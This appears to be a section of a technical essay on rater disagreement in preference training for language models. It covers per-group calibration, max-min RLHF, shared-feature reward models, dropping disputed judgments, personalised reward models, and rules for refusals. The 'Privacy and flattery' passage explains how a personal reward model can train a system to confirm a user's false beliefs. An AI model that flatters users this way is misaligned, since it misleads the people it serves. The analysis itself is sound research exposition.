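The signed error averages zero over all raters, so checking only the overall average would miss the problem. The minority's average of 0.53 also hides most of it, because the error on B partly cancels the error on A. Developers should break the figures down by topic and by features such as length, format and refusal, which cause much of the disagreement in real data. They should also report how many people are behind each figure, since a hundred ratings from three people are weak evidence about a group.

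With comparisons, the equivalent check is to compare the predicted shares with the actual ones. If the model predicts that 70% of people will choose one response, and several raters compare the pair, about 70% of them should choose it. Zeng and colleagues found that reward models trained on varied preferences tend to give extreme scores. They sorted predictions into ten confidence bands and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Repeating this calculation for each group of raters would show whose choices the model predicts with too much confidence.

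The last step is to train a second model, with five outputs, on the individual ratings and use it to list the responses with the widest predicted spread. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real users' prompts. They ranked the prompts by how divisive their model predicted the answers would be and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some systems had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the answer that complied. Another eight prompts were open to several readings. In six of those, a system had asked the user to clarify, and that system lost in five of the six.

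A developer should read such a list alongside an equal number of randomly chosen responses, and collect about 20 new ratings for each response in both sets. With 20 raters, the chance of missing a 20% minority altogether falls from 33% to about 1%, but it is still 36% for a 5% minority. If the new ratings vary no more on the listed responses than on the random ones, the second model hasn't learned to predict disagreement, and the developer will have to look for it by asking more people.

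## Acting on disagreement: keep the average, protect the worst-served group, or fit each person

A developer who knows that raters disagree can keep training for the average rating, train for the worst-served group (the max-min rule), or give different people different responses. With a 20% minority, these rules lead to different results.

| Rule | Response shown | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Mean |
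|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, choosing between A and B | A | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Max-min, choosing between A and B | B | 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Max-min, free to alternate between A and B | A 25%, B 75% | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Max-min, with C available | C | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Each group gets its own choice of A or B | A or B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

With only A and B to choose from, max-min lowers the mean rating by 0.2. Adding C makes it possible to protect the minority without lowering the mean, because C has the same mean as A. So it is worth generating more varied responses before accepting a lower average. Giving each group its own favourite does better than any shared response, but it requires identifying who is asking.

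### Training for the worst-served group

The best-known max-min method comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. It learns a separate reward model for each group without knowing in advance who belongs to which. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation then repeats two steps:

1. assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable;
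2. retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

It stops when the assignments settle. This requires an identifier for each annotator but no demographic information.

The policy $\pi$ is then trained to maximise

$$\min_u\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$ and $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL penalty. At each step, the algorithm works out which group currently has the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. If another group falls behind as a result, the next update goes to that group.

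Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews, and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The max-min policy wrote reviews that were positive and short. The two groups' wishes barely conflicted, so the test is more like a choice that includes C than a choice between only A and B.

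They then tested a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from three pairs of groups with different preferences. On one pair, they measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. For the second group, accuracy was 70% when the groups were the same size, 49% when the other group was twice as large, and 42%, worse than random guessing, when it was ten times as large.

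The trained policies showed the same pattern. The researchers measured how often each group preferred a policy's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. When the second group was outnumbered ten to one, ordinary RLHF won only 45% to 46% of the time by that group's standards, so training had made the model worse for it. The max-min policy won 56% to 60% of the time. By the first group's standards, every method won 52% to 58% of the time.

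This comparison favors max-min, however, because its reward models appear to have learned from groups of equal size, while the ordinary model had ten times as much data from one group as from the other. When ordinary RLHF was trained on equal groups, it won 52% to 54% of the time by the second group's standards, two to eight points behind max-min. With only 50 test prompts, gaps of that size could be chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from balanced data, which a developer could also get by reweighting raters.

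### When the minority is small

Max-min is meant for groups that ordinary training neglects, but a small group supplies little data for its own reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The smaller the minority, the worse the max-min policy served it. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before the two groups fared similarly.

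In theory, the bound on the error in a group's reward model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons the group supplies. A minority that supplies 5% of the data therefore has an error bound about 4.5 times as large as if it had supplied all of it. Max-min then trains the policy on the least reliable of the reward models.

Mukherjee and colleagues' solution is to let the groups share most of the model. They write group $u$'s reward as

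$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^{\top}Bw_u$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a language model's numerical representation of the prompt and response. The matrix $B$ extracts a few features that matter to people in general, and everyone's data helps to train it. Only the weights $w_u$, which set how much each feature matters to the group, are specific to that group. If both groups care whether an answer is correct, for example, the majority's data can teach the model to recognise correct answers for the minority too.

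They tested this on film reviews and school maths problems. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. In the maths test, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score for the trained policy's output.

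| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Policy trained on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

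Sharing features helped most when the minority was very small. In the maths test, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared features left out something that mattered only to the minority. Both methods did much worse than a policy trained on the true rewards. The experiments show how the methods perform with little data, but they don't show how real minorities would fare, because formulas generated all the preferences.

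### Deciding who is worst off

To find the worst-served group, a developer has to know how satisfied each group is relative to the others, and comparisons between responses don't reveal this. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge the problem in the conference version of *SharedRep-RLHF*. Their model doesn't allow a constant to be added to one group's rewards, so it assumes that satisfaction levels are comparable across groups. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm may direct its updates toward a group that is already well served.

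One way around this is to measure each group's gain over the responses it gets now, but the result then depends on the current system. If that system always writes A, switching to B would lower the majority's rating by one point, and switching to C would lower it by 0.6. Keeping A lowers nobody's rating, so a max-min rule applied to gains keeps A, and the minority keeps getting a response it rates 1. Applying the rule to the ratings themselves avoids this problem to the extent that people use the scale in the same way.

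Max-min also ignores group size, so a tiny group can block a response that almost everyone else prefers. Suppose 99% of users rate a good response 5 and 1% rate it 1, while everyone rates a poor response 2. Max-min picks the poor response because its lowest group rating is 2 instead of 1. That choice raises the rating from 1% of users by one point and lowers the mean from 4.96 to 2.

Whether such a group gets a veto depends on how finely the developer divides the raters. With only two groups, the 1% would probably be merged into a larger one, but with fifty it might get its own reward model. A group can also exploit the rule by exaggerating its ratings. If the minority claimed to rate C a 1, max-min would switch from C to B, which the minority prefers.

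A compromise is to score each response by a blend of the two rules:

$$(1-w)\times\text{mean}+w\times\text{lowest group average}$$

B overtakes A once $w$ exceeds 9%. In the veto example, the good response stays ahead until $w$ reaches 75%. Any weight between these values protects the 20% minority from a three-point loss without letting the 1% impose a poor response on everyone else. The developer could also set a minimum group size, or guarantee each group a minimum benefit instead of maximising the benefit to the worst-served group. Scoring by a low quantile is similar to max-min and doesn't require groups, but it doesn't show whether the same people lose every time.

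### Dropping disputed items

Some developers may prefer to avoid taking sides by training only on responses that judges agree about. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with AI judges. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a method that generates eight responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Two judges rated each response against a rubric. If their ratings differed by more than a set amount, the response received the average reward of the other responses, so it didn't directly affect training.

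The researchers graded the medical answers with HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Training on the average of the ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.307, compared with 0.338 for training with DeepSeek alone. Dropping disputed responses raised the averaged score to 0.347. The best version used a different pair of judges and also gave more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating. It scored 0.364. On science questions, the best version scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

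The results were very sensitive to the threshold.

| Gap at which a response is dropped (share of the scale) | Responses dropped | Score on 1,000 health prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.314 |
| 35% | 2% | 0.273 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.330 |
| 25% | 9% | 0.301 |
| 15% | 14% | 0.251 |

Only one of the four thresholds beat dropping nothing, and the strictest did worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.266. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% of responses should hurt and dropping 5% should help, so some of the variation is probably noise between training runs.

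AI judges that disagree about a medical answer may simply be making mistakes, but people may disagree because they want different things. In that case, a filter with a threshold of 30%, or 1.2 points on a five-point scale, would drop A because its two groups' ratings are three points apart, and would keep B and C. Training would then favour C over B but would not directly push the policy to write A more or less often. If the starting model often writes A, the minority will keep getting it. Liu and colleagues also warn that the filter could remove cases in which a single judge correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss.

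There is one setting in which a developer can discard every disputed comparison and still train for the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that this works if raters of every type judge every pair and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. To see why, take a panel of four majority raters and one minority rater who compare A and B. If they choose independently, the odds that all five pick A rather than all picking B are the product of their individual odds:

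$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=e^{1}\times e^{1}\times e^{1}\times e^{1}\times e^{-3}=e^{1}$$

The logarithm is 1, and dividing it by the number of raters, five, gives A's lead in the mean, 0.2. Although the developer keeps only unanimous panels, the minority's strong preference still affects the result by making unanimity for A rare.

But such a panel would agree less than 2% of the time, so the developer would throw away more than 98% of the data. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss that trains a policy directly on these judgments and reliably finds the best average policy has to ignore the disputed ones.

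They tested the method on a chatbot dataset with three simulated types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. The resulting reward model matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. But to build the training set, they resampled the simulated judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, which no one can do with real people. More practically, they suggest training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, and using the result to relabel the data.

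### Inferring one person's preferences

Gârbacea argues that developers should learn each person's preferences instead of looking for a single reward. She calls this a Pareto improvement, in which some people gain and nobody loses, as when each group gets its own choice of A or B. Her evidence includes results on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, where personalised models did 15% to 30% better than models that treated everyone alike.

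She answers the objection about cost by saying that a developer doesn't need a full copy of the model for every user. A small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, can store one person's preferences, and one existing system serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. The developer could also describe the user or include some of their past choices in the model's input, which requires no new parameters.

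Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, work out how a reward model can use past choices in this way. The model receives $N$ earlier comparisons by one person and predicts that person's choice between two new responses. In the simplified version that they analyse, the probability of choosing the first new response is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}z_l\,d_l^{\top}U\,d\right)$$

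Here $d$ lists how the first new response differs from the second, for example in length or formality, and $d_l$ does the same for the $l$-th earlier pair. The label $z_l$ is 1 if the person chose the first response in that pair and −1 if they chose the second. The matrix $U$, learned from many people, determines which differences count as similar. Each earlier choice acts as a vote, so if someone has repeatedly chosen the shorter of two answers, those votes favour the shorter new one.

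The model adapts to a new person without retraining, but it can fail for someone unlike the people it was trained on. Sun and colleagues prove that their simplified model gets some new people's probabilities wrong even with unlimited comparisons. As a preference grows stronger, the probability that the person chooses the preferred option approaches 100% and changes less and less, and a fixed matrix cannot correct for this flattening for everyone. If a person's choices follow Bradley–Terry, an ordinary logistic regression fitted to enough of them would recover the strength of that person's preferences.

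They also record how long people take to choose, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the strength of the preference. In simulations with GPT-2, adding response times to choices raised accuracy for people unlike those in the training data from 69.4% to 87.5%. In data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5%, with 16 earlier choices per person.

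Choosing a snack takes a few seconds, but comparing two chatbot answers requires reading them, so response times would also depend on the answers' length and the person's reading speed. Sun and colleagues accept that response times may be hard to collect reliably. Their theory also averages the times of several people with the same preferences, and a single person's time on one question is much noisier.

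Even one choice from each user can help if the developer already knows which groups exist. Suppose each new user compares two responses that differ as A and B do. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, 95% of the minority and 27% of the majority pick the response like B. A user who picks it has a 47% chance of belonging to the minority, up from 20%. B is the better response whenever that chance is above 25%, so the system should show B to these users and A to the rest. This raises the mean rating from 3.4 to 3.76, more than half of the possible gain. In practice the gain would be smaller, because groups are less distinct and a preference on one topic may not carry over to another.

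### Who gets poor predictions

A personal model helps a minority only if it predicts that minority's ratings well. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* by training 15 algorithms to predict individual annotators' ratings on 46 English datasets covering subjects such as hate speech, politeness and emotion. For each annotator, they measured how many items the person had rated and how often others disagreed with those ratings.

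Predictions were less accurate for annotators who disagreed with others more often. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added 0.025 to the squared error, measured as a share of the squared range of the scale (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 1 to 5, that is 0.4 squared points, more than the total variance of the ratings of C, which is 0.24. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

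Some of those annotators may have been careless, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. The study doesn't separate careless annotators from people with unusual but consistent views. Still, algorithms that learn from a pool of annotators will tend to do best on people who are typical of it, so personal models may work least well for the people who have the most to gain from them.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many items people had rated and how well the algorithms predicted their ratings. They suggest that people who care about privacy may lose little by sharing less. But they did not test this by removing anyone's data, and people who rate few items may differ from the rest in other ways. In PRISM, which had few ratings per person, blending each person's adjustment with the average worked better than fitting it separately. Predictions for a new user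 should likewise start from the average and move away from it only as evidence about that user accumulates.

### Privacy and flattery

Gârbacea warns that systems that record people's preferences can infer their political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from seemingly harmless choices about style and content. A system that only needs to know that someone likes short answers can store that preference and discard the conversations it came from. She also recommends letting users view, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

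Flattery is harder to prevent, because it can result from an accurate reward model. Suppose someone believes a false claim and gives a 5 to answers that confirm it and a 2 to answers that correct it. A personal reward model that predicts these ratings perfectly will train the policy to confirm the claim. In a shared model, ratings from people who don't believe the claim will lower the score of answers that confirm it. Averaging gives no protection when most raters share the mistake, but it does prevent each user from training the system to agree with them.

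Gârbacea thinks personalised systems could trap people in their current opinions, or gradually shift their preferences in directions that suit the company. She replies partly that a single model for everyone also manipulates people, by making them more alike. This is not very convincing, because a personalised model can exploit a person's weaknesses in ways that a uniform model can't. Her stronger argument is that developers can limit what they personalise. She would let systems adapt their style, tone, level of detail and technical difficulty to the user, require safeguards for sensitive topics, and keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

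### Choosing a rule for each kind of question

A system can use different rules for different decisions. Length and format, which cause much of the disagreement in preference data, are good candidates for personal models because they mainly affect the user, who can easily notice and correct a wrong guess. Often the system can offer a setting or ask instead of inferring the preference.

When everyone has to get the same response, or the system can't identify who is asking, the choice is between maximizing the average rating and giving the worst-served group some protection.

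| Situation | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Style, length or technical level | Fit the person, starting from the average |
| One response for all, and different people lose each time | Average |
| One response for all, and the same group keeps losing badly | Blend of the mean and the lowest group average, with a limit on the cost to others |
| Judges disagree because some are making mistakes | Drop the item or check it again |
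| A factual question | Check the facts, whatever the ratings |
| When to refuse a request | One rule for everyone, chosen openly |

Refusals are the hardest case because raters often disagree about them, but fitting them to each person would defeat their purpose. Someone who wants help with a crime will give every refusal a 1. Refusals therefore need a shared rule, and ratings alone can't determine that rule. The people a harmful answer would hurt usually aren't among its raters, so neither the average nor max-min reflects their interests unless the developer adds them.

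Shirali and colleagues also see a case for using the same policy for everyone when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Gârbacea proposes settling such standards through open deliberation, with a way for people to contest the result. At a minimum, a developer can publish whose judgments counted, how much weight each group had, and what the choice would have been under a different rule. For A and B, that would mean reporting that A's average is 0.2 higher and that a fifth of users give A a rating of 1.
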